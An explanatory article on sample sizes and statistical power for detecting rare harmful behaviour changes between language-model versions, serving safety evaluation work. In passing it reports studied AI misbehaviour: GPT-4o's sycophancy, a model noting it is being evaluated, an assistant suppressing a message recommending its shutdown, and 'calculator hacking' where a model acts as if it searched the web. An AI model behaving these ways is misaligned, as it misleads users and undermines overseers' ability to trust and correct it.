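# Sample sizes and statistical power for detecting rare behaviour changes between model versions

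## What is being measured when two model versions are compared

Companies that build assistants on large language models replace those models several times a year, sometimes with a new model and sometimes with a further-trained copy of the old one. Before each replacement, the developer samples outputs from the current and updated versions to check for a regression, meaning that some unwanted behaviour has appeared or become more common. If the behaviour is common, a few hundred outputs will usually reveal a large regression. If it occurs once in 100,000 outputs, a few hundred will almost certainly contain no case of it from either version, and the developer has to work out how large a sample they need. That depends on what they want to know, because "the update made it worse" can mean at least four different things.

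### How an update changes behaviour

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Staff first trained the model to imitate good responses. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. Developers often tested many small adjustments separately and then combined them into one updated model. In the April 2025 update, each adjustment had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the reward signal that had limited sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to roll it back three days after the rollout finished.

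A trained habit can also appear outside the context it was trained in. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to a reward meant for one optional personality, "Nerdy". The reward happened to favour metaphors with creatures in them. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT responses and 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", yet during training the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in outputs without the Nerdy instructions. A harmful habit could spread in the same way, and a developer who tests only the area an update was meant to change can miss its effects elsewhere.

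Behaviour can also change without new training. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) point out in *Test Before You Deploy* that providers change safety policies and serving software too, often without announcing a new version. For testing, a "version" is therefore best taken as the whole system that answers the user: the trained model, its standing instructions, its filters and its sampling settings.

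### Why one output per prompt is not the whole answer

At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. Even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token, the output often varies between runs. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that servers process requests in batches whose size varies with the load, and that a different batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers. This produces tiny numerical differences that are sometimes enough to change the output.

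Whether a model refuses a harmful request can also vary between attempts. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, five times at each of several temperatures, and had another model label every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At temperature 1.0, between 12.6% and 23.6% of the requests received more than one label across the five attempts, depending on the model. At temperature 0 the range was 4.9% to 12.0%, though some of that variation came from inconsistent labelling.

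Each prompt x has a probability q(x) that a version's output on it shows the behaviour, so it is wrong to divide prompts into those on which the version fails and those on which it does not. The behaviour rate, p, is the average of q(x) over a population of prompts, called the prompt distribution, and it means little unless that population is stated.

### The unit of trial, and a running example

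A rate also needs a unit, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) use the assistant turn, meaning one reply, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They pick a user message at random from past ChatGPT traffic, keep the conversation up to that point, generate one new reply with the updated version, and have a grader model label only that reply. Each sampled turn is a single trial with a yes-or-no result.

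A system's measured failure rate depends on whether the unit is a turn, a conversation or a task. If 1 in 100,000 turns fails and failures are independent, about 1 in 10,000 ten-turn conversations and 1 in 500 agent tasks of 200 turns will contain at least one failure. If failures cluster, fewer conversations and tasks are affected. Some harms emerge only over several turns, such as when an agent destroys a backup through a series of steps that each look reasonable. A grader who sees single turns will not find these harms, so the task has to be the trial.

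The example used from here on is an assistant that handles 10 million turns a day, with a harmful behaviour that must stay below 1 in 100,000 turns. A version exactly at that limit produces the behaviour about 100 times a day, or 36,500 times a year. The limit is strict but realistic. For extremist content, Williams and colleagues report 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 cases per 100,000 turns in four successive GPT-5-series deployments, so the rate crossed the example's limit at every update, although the lowest of these figures rest on a handful of cases. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the lowest rate its method could measure, as the company ran it, was about 1 in 200,000 messages, only a factor of two below the limit. Many evaluations are far smaller. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* contrasts tests on thousands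 of examples with deployments that might process billions of queries a day. In a test of 3,000 outputs, a version exactly at the limit would show no failures 97% of the time.

### False alarms, missed regressions, power and confidence

The terms are easier to illustrate with a more common behaviour. Suppose the previous version is known to fail on 1% of outputs. The developer draws 300 outputs from the updated version and raises an alarm if seven or more fail.

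Suppose a test of 300 responses reports a regression when it finds seven or more failures. If the true failure rate is still 1%, three failures are expected, but chance alone will produce a false alarm in about 3% of such tests. If the rate has tripled to 3%, about 80% of tests will detect the regression and the other 20% will miss it. The probability of detecting a tripling when it has occurred, here 80%, is the test's power against a tripling. Lowering the threshold to six failures raises the power to 89% but also raises the false alarm rate to 8%, and only a larger sample can improve both.

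Suppose the developer declares the failure rate below 1% if none of the 300 outputs fails. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no failures is 0.99^300, or 4.9%, and it is lower still if the true rate is higher. The rule therefore wrongly clears a version with a rate of 1% or more in fewer than 5% of tests, so a sample with no failures gives an upper bound of 1% at 95% confidence. Power here means the chance that a version with a true rate below 1% passes. A version that fails on average once in 1,000 outputs would pass 74% of the time.

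The 95% describes how the release procedure performs over many repetitions, not the probability that a particular version is safe. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) make this point about their own release rule in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, warning that the guarantee does not limit the proportion of bad versions among those that pass. If a developer submitted only bad versions, few would be released, but all of those released would be bad.

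The rates of false alarms and missed changes can both be measured by experiment. In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) ran their test for any change in toxicity on a model paired with itself under different random seeds, and it raised false alarms less than 5% of the time. They also ran it on copies whose safety training they had undone, using up to 2,000 samples per run, and it detected almost 80% even of the copies that had changed least. This detection rate measures power to detect a broad shift in toxicity scores, and is little guide to the power to detect a failure that occurs once in 100,000 turns.

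### Four quantities

Let q0(x) and q1(x) be the probabilities that the previous and the updated version show the behaviour on prompt x, and let E stand for the average over the prompt distribution. A comparison of the two versions might be after any of these:

- The updated version's rate, p1 = E[q1], is the share of turns that will show the behaviour after release. The previous version does not enter into it.
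- The net change, p1 − p0, is the difference between the two rates. Improvements on some prompts cancel deteriorations on others.
- The newly added risk, E[max(q1 − q0, 0)], counts only the prompts on which the probability rose and gives no credit for improvement elsewhere.
- The new-failure share is the proportion of prompts on which, with one output drawn from each version, the previous version's output is fine and the updated version's shows the behaviour. For independently drawn outputs its expected value is E[(1 − q0)q1].

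In the running example, suppose the previous version fails 80 times a day, always on questions about medication, which make up 1% of turns. The table gives the four quantities for three possible updates, in cases per 10 million turns.

| Updated version | Rate p1 | Net change | Newly added risk | New-failure share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails exactly as before | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Medication fixed, 80 failures on legal questions | 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
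| 20 failures on medication, 40 on legal questions | 60 | −20 | 40 | 60 |

The first two updates have the same rate and the same net change, but one leaves everyone's risk unchanged while the other shifts all of it to people who ask about the law. The third is an improvement overall, but it adds 40 harmful replies a day where there were none before.

Real updates produce this kind of movement, at least for accuracy. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, gave 2,000 exam questions to two generations of the Qwen model, ten times each. Overall accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but it reliably improved on 306 questions and reliably deteriorated on 254. On half of these questions, the number of correct answers out of ten changed by about nine or more, which is too large a change to attribute to sampling noise. Exam questions cannot show whether rare harmful behaviours change in both directions to the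 same degree.

The same problem arises in medicine, where a patient either receives a treatment or does not, so nobody sees the other outcome. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) defines the "fraction negatively affected" as the probability that an intervention worsens an individual's outcome, which an average effect can hide. *What's the Harm?* (2022) shows that even experimental data can only bound this fraction. With language models, an experimenter can run both versions on the same prompt as often as the budget allows, and so estimate the probabilities q0(x) and q1(x) themselves. The experimenter still cannot know whether a particular user who received a harmful reply from the new version would have received a harmless one from the previous version. The newly added risk is the smallest share of such users that the two sets of probabilities allow.

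Estimating it directly would be very expensive, since telling a probability of 0.0008 from zero on a single prompt takes thousands of outputs. There is a cheaper way to limit it. On every prompt,

q1 − q0 ≤ max(q1 − q0, 0) ≤ q1.

The left-hand inequality holds because the larger of a number and zero is never less than the number. The right-hand one holds because neither probability can be negative. Averaging over prompts gives

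p1 − p0 ≤ newly added risk ≤ p1.

A developer who has shown that p1 is below 1 in 100,000 has therefore also shown that the newly added risk is below 1 in 100,000, without sampling any outputs from the previous version. The bound can be loose, as in the table's first row, where it allows 80 new failures a day when there are actually none.

### A model compared with itself

The new-failure share looks like the most natural of the four, and it is the easiest to misread. Take a model that fails 1% of the time on every prompt and compare it with itself. Nothing has changed, so the net change and the newly added risk are both zero. But the first output is fine with probability 0.99 and the second fails with probability 0.01, so 0.99% of prompts show a "new" failure. On a test set of 100,000 prompts that makes about 990 apparent regressions. (About 990 other prompts will show an apparent repair,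 which people are less likely to investigate.)

The new-failure share comes from studies of model updates, which use the term negative flip for an answer that was right before the update and wrong after it. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compute the flip rate among the questions that the old model answered correctly, from one temperature-0 output per version. If outputs at temperature 0 really are repeatable, every q is 0 or 1, and the new-failure share exactly equals the newly added risk. If outputs vary by chance, the share can only be larger. For a rare behaviour it is almost the same as p1, as the last column of the table shows, so it adds almost no information beyond p1.

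Drawing more outputs per prompt reduces the spurious risk only slowly. Suppose the developer draws ten outputs from each version on each prompt, estimates both probabilities, and averages the increases across prompts, counting decreases as zero. When the model is compared with itself, the spurious risk falls only from 0.99% to 0.91%. With a thousand outputs per version on each prompt, it is still about 0.18%. Subtracting the share found when the previous version is compared with itself removes the false signal, but for a rare behaviour this leaves roughly the net change, which doesn't distinguish old failures from new ones.

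Single outputs can also hide real changes. For an update of the Llama model, Cacioli compared one temperature-0 answer per version with the ten repeated answers. Of the 329 questions where the single answers indicated a change, 25% showed no reliable change on repetition. Of the 425 questions that had reliably changed, 42% showed no change in the single answers. Part of the mismatch may come from the difference in temperature, since the repeated answers used 0.7.

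### Which quantity for which release decision

An absolute limit, such as 1 failure in 100,000 turns, applies to p1, the updated version's failure rate. Testing it requires outputs from the updated version only, and if n independent outputs contain no failures, the upper bound on p1 is roughly 3/n. However, the limit can block an improvement when the previous version already exceeds it. If the previous version fails 150 times a day and the updated one 120, and both are over the limit, the rule blocks an update that would prevent 30 failures a day.

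The net change between versions determines whether users as a whole are better or worse off. Measuring it requires outputs from both versions, preferably on the same prompts. Checking only the net change is a poor safeguard over time, because ten updates in a row that each add a tolerated 10 failures a day use up the entire allowance of 100.

The newly added risk is the relevant measure for a hospital or law firm that relies on the assistant for one kind of question and gains nothing from improvements elsewhere. Where the bound from p1 is too loose, Zhang and colleagues offer a workable compromise, which is to divide the prompts into slices before the test, such as by topic or customer group, and limit the net change within each. In the table's second row, the overall net change is zero, but the slice of legal questions contains all 80 new failures. Offsetting changes within a slice stay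 hidden, and each slice needs its own sample.

Release decisions should not be based on the new-failure share, but the prompts that produced the new failures are worth keeping so that both versions can be sampled on them many more times.

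## How many outputs bound the updated version's rate

The simplest way to test a limit on the failure rate is to draw n independent outputs from the updated version and pass it only if none shows the behaviour. The required n depends on the limit and on how often the developer is willing to pass a version that exceeds it.

### The zero-failure bound

If one output shows the behaviour with probability p, then it is free of it with probability 1 − p, and n independent outputs are all free of it with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability shrinks as p grows. The upper confidence bound at 95% is the value of p at which it reaches 5%:

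(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If none of n outputs shows the behaviour, the 95% upper bound on the updated version's rate is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. A version with any higher rate would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln 0.05 is −2.996, so n is about 3/p and the bound is about 3/n. For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05. Its logarithm is −4.605, so the bound is about 4.6/n.

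| Rate to rule out | Clean outputs needed, 95% confidence | Clean outputs needed, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 1 in 1 million | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |
| 1 in 10 million | 29,957,322 | 46,051,700 |

Going from 95% to 99% confidence takes 54% more outputs, and lowering the limit on the rate tenfold takes ten times as many. The running example, with its limit of 1 in 100,000, needs 299,572 clean outputs, or about 3% of one day's traffic. A limit of 1 in 10 million would need three days' traffic.

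Statisticians call the 3/n approximation the rule of three. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, credit it to a 1981 note by Louis and to Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* They also retell an example from the 1983 paper that closely resembles a model update. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent replaces it, and none of the first 167 patients reacts. The upper bound is 3/167, or 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known risk, so the new agent could still be ten times as dangerous.

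*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminds surgeons of the rule of three because they often mistook a series of operations without a complication for evidence of zero risk. The paper recommends the rule, which sets the 95% upper bound at 3/n, for samples above 30. At n = 30 the rule gives 10%, against an exact bound of 9.5%, and the gap narrows as n grows.

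### What a clean sample can miss

A sample of 1,000 outputs has a 90% chance (0.9999^1000) of missing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 outputs. In the running example, such a behaviour would produce 1,000 harmful replies a day, ten times the limit. A 95% chance of seeing at least one case requires 29,956 outputs. This matches the figure in the table because both calculations use the same equation.

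Published evaluations report many zero counts from samples too small to support strong conclusions. Williams and colleagues had a grader search GPT-5.2's written reasoning for remarks that it was undergoing a safety evaluation. In one private set of questions, the grader found none in 360 responses, which puts an upper bound of 0.83% on the rate. In real ChatGPT traffic, the rate was 0.018%. The zero count is therefore compatible with a rate up to 46 times the rate in ordinary use, and it cannot show that the model made such remarks less often on those questions than with users.

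The UK AI Security Institute had the same difficulty when it built tests of what it calls unsanctioned behaviour, such as an AI assistant suppressing a message that recommends shutting it down. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first versions of the tests typically produced no cases. Five hundred runs of such a test without a case would still not rule out a rate of 0.6%. The researchers changed the scenarios until the behaviour appeared, then studied how its rate depended on features of the scenario, such as whether the model's goals conflicted with those of its users. This suited their purpose, but a rate measured in a scenario adjusted to provoke a behaviour does not estimate its rate in the original scenario, let alone in deployment.

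### Allowing some failures

The zero-failure test uses the smallest sample that can establish a limit, but it rejects many good versions. Suppose an updated version fails once in 500,000 outputs, a fifth of the permitted rate. In 299,572 outputs it produces 0.6 failures on average, so about 45% of the time it produces at least one and is rejected.

A larger sample allows the developer to tolerate a few failures without weakening the guarantee. The exact method, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, extends the zero-failure equation. If k of the n outputs fail, the upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would occur with probability 5%. For one failure this means solving

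(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05

where the first term is the probability of no failures and the other is the probability of exactly one. For rare behaviours the solution is about 4.74/n. With two failures it is about 6.30/n, with three 7.75/n and with ten 16.96/n. These are one-sided bounds. Statistical software often reports a two-sided 95% interval by default, which puts 2.5% on each side, and its upper end for zero failures is about 3.7/n instead of 3/n.

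Each row of the next table describes a test of whether the updated version's rate is below 1 in 100,000. A version exactly at that limit passes each test 5% of the time.

| Failures allowed | Outputs needed | Pass rate if true rate is half the limit | A fifth of the limit | A tenth of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299,572 | 22% | 55% | 74% |
| 1 | about 474,000 | 31% | 75% | 92% |
| 2 | about 630,000 | 39% | 87% | 97% |
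| 5 | about 1.05 million | 57% | 98% | over 99% |
| 10 | about 1.70 million | 77% | over 99% | over 99% |

If the updated version's true failure rate is a fifth of the limit, doubling the sample to 630,000 outputs and allowing up to two failures raises its chance of passing from 55% to 87%. A version that is only slightly better than required needs a much larger sample. If the true rate is 80 failures a day against a limit of 100, the developer needs about 14 million outputs, more than a day's traffic, for an 80% chance of showing that the version meets the limit. A developer who wants a small test therefore has to build a version with a failure rate well below the limit, or set the limit well above the rate they expect.

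The developer has to choose a row before sampling. If they start with 299,572 outputs, find one failure, and then extend the sample to 474,000 and apply the one-failure rule, a version exactly at the limit has two chances to pass. It then passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Extending the sample again to 630,000 and allowing two failures raises this to 9.4%.

### Testing for many behaviours at once

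A developer usually checks for more than one behaviour. Williams and colleagues tracked 20, including harassment and inventing the results of tool calls. The developer can use the same sampled outputs for all the behaviours if graders check each output for every one. Whether the confidence level then needs correcting depends on how the developer will use the results.

If release requires all 20 behaviours to pass, no correction is needed to keep bad versions out. A version that exceeds the limit on harassment can be released only if it passes the harassment test, which happens at most 5% of the time, whatever the results of the other 19 tests. But good versions rarely pass all 20. Suppose every rate is a fifth of its limit and failures of different kinds occur independently. The chance of passing all 20 zero-failure tests is below 1 in 100,000. Allowing two failures per behaviour raises it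 to only 6%, but allowing five raises it to 66% and ten to 98%. A developer with 20 limits therefore needs a sample of 1 million to 2 million, where one limit might have needed 630,000.

A developer who publishes a separate bound for each behaviour and wants all of them to be right at once needs a correction. If 20 behaviours are independent and all exactly at the limit, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them shows no failures in 299,572 outputs and gets a bound that is too low. The usual correction divides the permitted 5% error by 20, leaving 0.25% for each behaviour. This works whether or not the behaviours are related, because the probability of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). The required number of clean outputs only doubles, from 299,572 to about 599,000, because it grows logarithmically as the permitted error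 shrinks.

Updates can also introduce behaviours that nobody had listed. Before examining GPT-5.4's traffic, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis (H3) that no new type of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at or above a stated threshold. To find new types, they ran an automated audit of about 700,000 conversations collected after release. They calculated the threshold as follows.

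An audit might overlook a single odd reply, so they assumed that it would recognise a new type once the sample contained at least 10 cases. They also assumed that there were at most 10 new types, and allowed a 5% total probability of missing any whose rate exceeded the threshold. By the union bound, keeping the probability of missing each one to 0.5% is enough. The threshold is therefore the rate at which 700,000 turns have a 0.5% probability of containing fewer than 10 cases. The expected number of cases at that rate is 20, and 20 divided by 700,000 is 2.86 in 100,000.

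In the running example, a behaviour at this threshold would appear 286 times a day. The threshold is this high mainly because discovery requires 10 cases. If one case were enough, the threshold would fall to 0.76 in 100,000. The assumed number of types matters much less, since allowing for 100 types would raise the threshold only to 3.39 in 100,000. Under the original assumptions, the audit would need 2 million turns to lower the threshold to 1 in 100,000.

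Dividing by ten is stricter than the hypothesis requires, because an audit can give a false all-clear only if it misses every new type above the threshold, including the most common one. Allowing a 5% chance of missing that one type would give a threshold of 2.24 in 100,000 from the same data. The union bound matters when the audit finds some new types and the developer wants to claim that the audit found every new type above the threshold.

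H3 also assumes perfect recall, meaning that the audit never misses a new type with 10 or more cases in the sample. If it missed one in ten such types, it would miss a single new behaviour at the threshold about 10% of the time instead of 0.5%, and a larger sample would not bring that below 10%. The audit of GPT-5.4 found no new type, as the hypothesis predicted. Williams and colleagues describe the evidence that it would have found one as limited, because it rests on one relatively common behaviour. In a retrospective test, the auditing method found "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. In GPT-5.4's own traffic, that behaviour occurred 35 times per 100,000 turns, twelve times the threshold.

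### Bayesian bounds and the previous version's record

A developer who wants the probability that this particular version's rate is below the limit has to use Bayesian statistics, because a confidence bound does not give that probability. The Bayesian method starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible rates before the test. The usual prior for a failure rate is a beta distribution with parameters a and b, which carries roughly the same information as having already seen a failures in a + b outputs. After k failures in n new outputs, the parameters become a + k and b + n − k. The 95% upper bound is the rate below which the updated distribution places 95% of its probability.

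With zero failures, the prior strongly affects the bound, even when it is meant to contain no information. A uniform prior, with a = b = 1, treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely and gives a bound of 3/(n + 1), nearly the same as the rule of three's 3/n. The Jeffreys prior, with a = b = 0.5, gives about 1.92/n. As a and b approach zero, so does the bound. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) shows that among the common non-informative priors, only the uniform prior and one by Zellner agree with the rule of three.

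With a Jeffreys prior, the running example needs about 192,000 clean outputs instead of 299,572, because here 95% is the probability that the rate is below the limit. That probability is correct only for someone who accepts the Jeffreys prior, which favours rates near 0 and near 1, as a fair description of what they knew beforehand. A version exactly at the limit produces 192,000 clean outputs about 15% of the time, so releasing on this basis would let such versions through three times as often as the zero-failure test does.

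The Jeffreys prior can also be used to avoid predicting a rate of exactly zero. Williams and colleagues estimate the rate with the average it gives, (k + 0.5)/(n + 1), which is about 0.5/n for a clean sample. This average should not be read as an upper bound, since the Jeffreys upper bound is nearly four times as high. For a clean sample of 299,572 in the running example, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 100 harmful replies a day, while the Jeffreys average gives an estimate of about 17. The upper bound is the right number for checking a limit, and the average is the right one for estimating how many users will be affected.

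Winkler and colleagues describe a case in which using the bound as an estimate of the rate was misleading. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate gives a 1.8% probability that she had the disorder. This probability is low because the bound is a high estimate of the false-positive rate. Using the average from their own prior instead gives 5.3%, almost three times as high.

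They argue that people should put what they know into the prior instead of pretending to know nothing. A prior that is symmetric around 50%, such as the uniform or Jeffreys prior, gives even odds that a new contrast agent harms most patients, which no radiologist would believe. In their version of the contrast-agent example, the prior's average is the old agent's risk of 0.15%, and it gives a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is under five times that. After 167 patients without a reaction, the upper bound is 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three.

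The contrast-agent result shows how much of this method's answer can come from the prior. That matters for model updates, where the method looks very attractive because the developer may have graded millions of outputs from the previous version. If the new agent were as risky as the old one, 167 patients would show no reaction 78% of the time, so the data hardly distinguish an equal risk from a lower one. The upper bound is still below the old agent's known risk because of the shape of the fitted prior. Its average is 0.15%, but it puts about two-thirds of its probability on risks below 1 in a million, which the two stated assumptions do not require.

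The problem is worse when the developer adds the previous version's counts directly. Suppose the previous version had 2 failures in 1 million graded outputs, and the developer combines these with a Jeffreys prior. The upper bound is then 0.55 in 100,000, so the updated version meets the limit of 1 in 100,000 before the developer samples any of its outputs. If the developer then samples 100,000 outputs, the updated version can fail on up to three of them and still meet the limit. A version with three times the permitted rate would pass this test 65% of the time.

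The calculation assumes that the update didn't change the rate, but the test is meant to find out whether it did. A predecessor's record is better evidence in branches of engineering where designers change one part, can test it separately and understand how it affects the rest. Further training doesn't isolate changes in this way. For example, ChatGPT's goblins spread beyond the personality that was rewarded for them. The measured rates of 11 of the 20 behaviours that Williams and colleagues tracked also changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

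Past updates can still inform a prior if the developer uses them to estimate how much rates tend to change between versions. A record of many updates might show that one in ten at least triples the rate of some harmful behaviour. Outputs from a single previous version can't show this, however many there are. A developer who uses such a prior should also report the result without it, so that readers can see how much the new outputs contributed.

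### How far testing alone can go

Software engineers reached the limits of this kind of testing decades ago. Butler and Finelli worked at NASA on flight-control software, which was required to have a failure probability of about 1 in a billion over a ten-hour flight. Their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers testing based only on inputs and outputs. A system that just meets the requirement runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails. Observing one failure would take an average of more than a million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

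They also examined whether testers could do better by fixing each bug and extrapolating from the improvement. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% to below 0.1% as six bugs were removed. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 bugs had been removed, but finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. The same reasoning applies to a developer who finds a harmful output, trains the model further to remove it and wants to keep the clean outputs collected so far. Those outputs came from a different version, so the developer has to restart the count from zero unless they are willing to assume that the repair did no harm elsewhere.

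Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs in service but run quickly in tests. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would meet the same standard. They set this exception aside because flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second. A language model is closer to the exception, since a developer can generate outputs on many machines at once and state the limit per turn. In the running example, a developer could feasibly test 299,572 or even 1.7 million outputs.

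Bounding the rate this way stops being feasible for harms that should almost never happen. Suppose the developer wants to show, at 95% confidence, that a catastrophic reply will occur on average less than once a year. The rule of three then requires a sample three times as large as the year's traffic, with no catastrophic replies in it. The example's assistant handles 3.65 billion turns a year, so the test would need about 11 billion outputs. Williams and colleagues similarly note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million (the chance is about 10%).

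Evidence other than testing can help, but Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, concluded that it would not be enough for the most demanding requirements. Even the combined evidence from testing, records of past repairs, redundant designs and good engineering practice often fell short by several orders of magnitude. The alternatives they saw were to not deploy the system or to accept a less strict requirement, at least early in its life. They left that choice open, as a decision about how much risk is tolerable.

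Later readers often took the earlier work to set a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, such as a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back after twenty years, denies this. It says the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget, and that cheaper computing had already moved it. It adds that once testing is cheap, doubts about the test matter more, including whether it reproduces real use and whether its results are judged correctly. For a language model, a grader judges the outputs. If the grader wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless outputs, it will report about ten false cases for every real one in a version exactly at the example's limit, however many outputs the developer draws.

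## Testing whether the rate rose

An updated version can stay within its limit and still be worse than the version it replaces. If the assistant in the running example goes from 20 harmful replies a day to 80, it is still below its limit of 100 but produces four times as many as before. Detecting such a rise usually takes far more outputs than checking that a version is within its limit.

### Separate samples from each version

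Suppose the developer draws the same number of turns from each version and counts the failures. The simplest test ignores the clean outputs and looks only at how the failures divide between the versions. With equal sample sizes and a rare behaviour, each failure comes from the updated version with probability

p1 / (p0 + p1)

Suppose both versions are sampled equally. If their rates are equal, each occurrence of the behaviour has a one-half chance of coming from the new version, so the split between versions behaves like a series of fair coin tosses. If the rate has doubled, that chance is two thirds. As *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (2020) points out, the test works the same way whatever the underlying rate, so the developer doesn't need to know how rare the behaviour was to begin with.

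The p-value is the probability that fair coin tosses would give the updated version at least as large a share as it has in the observed split. A developer who accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm reports a rise when the p-value is 5% or less. The table shows the splits needed to meet that threshold.

| Failures from previous version | Failures needed from updated version | p-value |
|---|---|---|
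| 0 | 5 | 3.1% |
| 1 | 7 | 3.5% |
| 2 | 9 | 3.3% |
| 3 | 10 | 4.6% |
| 5 | 13 | 4.8% |
| 10 | 20 | 4.9% |

Now suppose the rate doubles from 1 to 2 in 100,000, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting it. Writing θ for the updated version's expected share of the failures, here two thirds, the total number of failures needed is approximately

[(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(θ(1 − θ))) / (θ − 0.5)]²

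The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal distribution that cut off the top 5% and the top 20%. The formula gives 54 failures. The two versions together produce an average of three failures for every 100,000 turns drawn from each, so the test needs about 1.8 million turns per version. The exact test needs closer to 60 failures and 2 million turns per version, because whole-number counts rarely allow a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%. Detecting a smaller rise, from 1 to 1.5 in 100,000, takes about 153 failures and 6.1 million turns per version.

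A rise is easier to detect when the previous version never shows the behaviour. If both versions run for the same number of turns, five failures from the updated version and none from the previous one are enough, since the chance of that split would be only 1/32 if the rates were equal. An updated version that fails once in 100,000 turns has an 80% chance of producing at least five failures in about 670,000 turns, so the developer needs that many turns from each version.

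The number of failures matters more than the number of outputs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated that it takes 3,679 prompts per model to show that a harm rate has halved from 1% to 0.5%, the reverse of detecting a rise. Together, the two samples would contain 55 failures on average, almost the same total as in the running example. Kaur also simulated this comparison at the sizes of eight public safety test sets, the largest with 2,100 prompts, and none gave 80% power. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, gave 22.6%. AdvBench is large enough to show that a single model's rate is below 1%, which takes 299 outputs with no failures.

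The tests require so many failures because each one provides little information. If a version's rate is either 1 or 2 in 100,000, Kaur's formulas imply that a single failure can at most double the odds of the higher rate. In the two-version test, a failure from the updated version raises the odds of a doubling by only a third, and one from the previous version lowers them by a third.

### Using a larger sample from the previous version

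The two samples don't have to be the same size. If the developer has graded ten turns from the previous version for each new one, equal failure rates would put 1/11 of the failures in the new sample on average, and the test compares the observed share with 1/11. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) applies this method to timber deliveries, where inspectors found 2 defective pieces among 30 from one supplier and 4 among 35 from another. If the defect rates were equal, each defective piece would have a 35/65 chance of coming from the second supplier, and at least 4 of the 6 would come from that supplier 42% of the time. The data therefore don't show a difference between the suppliers, although the second sample's defect rate is 1.7 times the first's.

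The previous version is already in use, so the developer may have many graded turns from it. With 9 million old turns, about 900,000 new turns would be enough to detect a doubling from 1 to 2 in 100,000, which is half as many as would be needed if both samples were the same size. The reduction is larger when the behaviour is new. If there are 19 old turns for each new one and the behaviour appears in none of the old turns, a single occurrence in the new turns gives a p-value of 1/20. About 161,000 new turns give an 80% chance of detecting a new behaviour that occurs in 1 in 100,000 turns, provided the developer has 3.1 million turns from the previous version in which it never appears.

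The test works only if both samples come from the same prompt distribution and the same grader scored them. If users have started asking riskier questions since the old turns were collected, the extra failures will look like an effect of the update.

### Running both versions on the same prompts

Giving both versions the same prompts ensures that neither gets a harder set by chance. The two sets of results are then no longer independent, so the usual choice is McNemar's test, published in 1947. It uses only the discordant pairs, which are the prompts on which one version shows the behaviour and the other does not. Prompts on which both versions show it, or neither does, add equally to the two counts and so do not affect the difference.

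If the two rates are equal, the failure in a discordant pair is equally likely to come from either version, so the p-values in the table above still apply, with discordant pairs in place of failures. Like any test of the net change, McNemar's test cannot detect new failures on some prompts that are offset by improvements on others.

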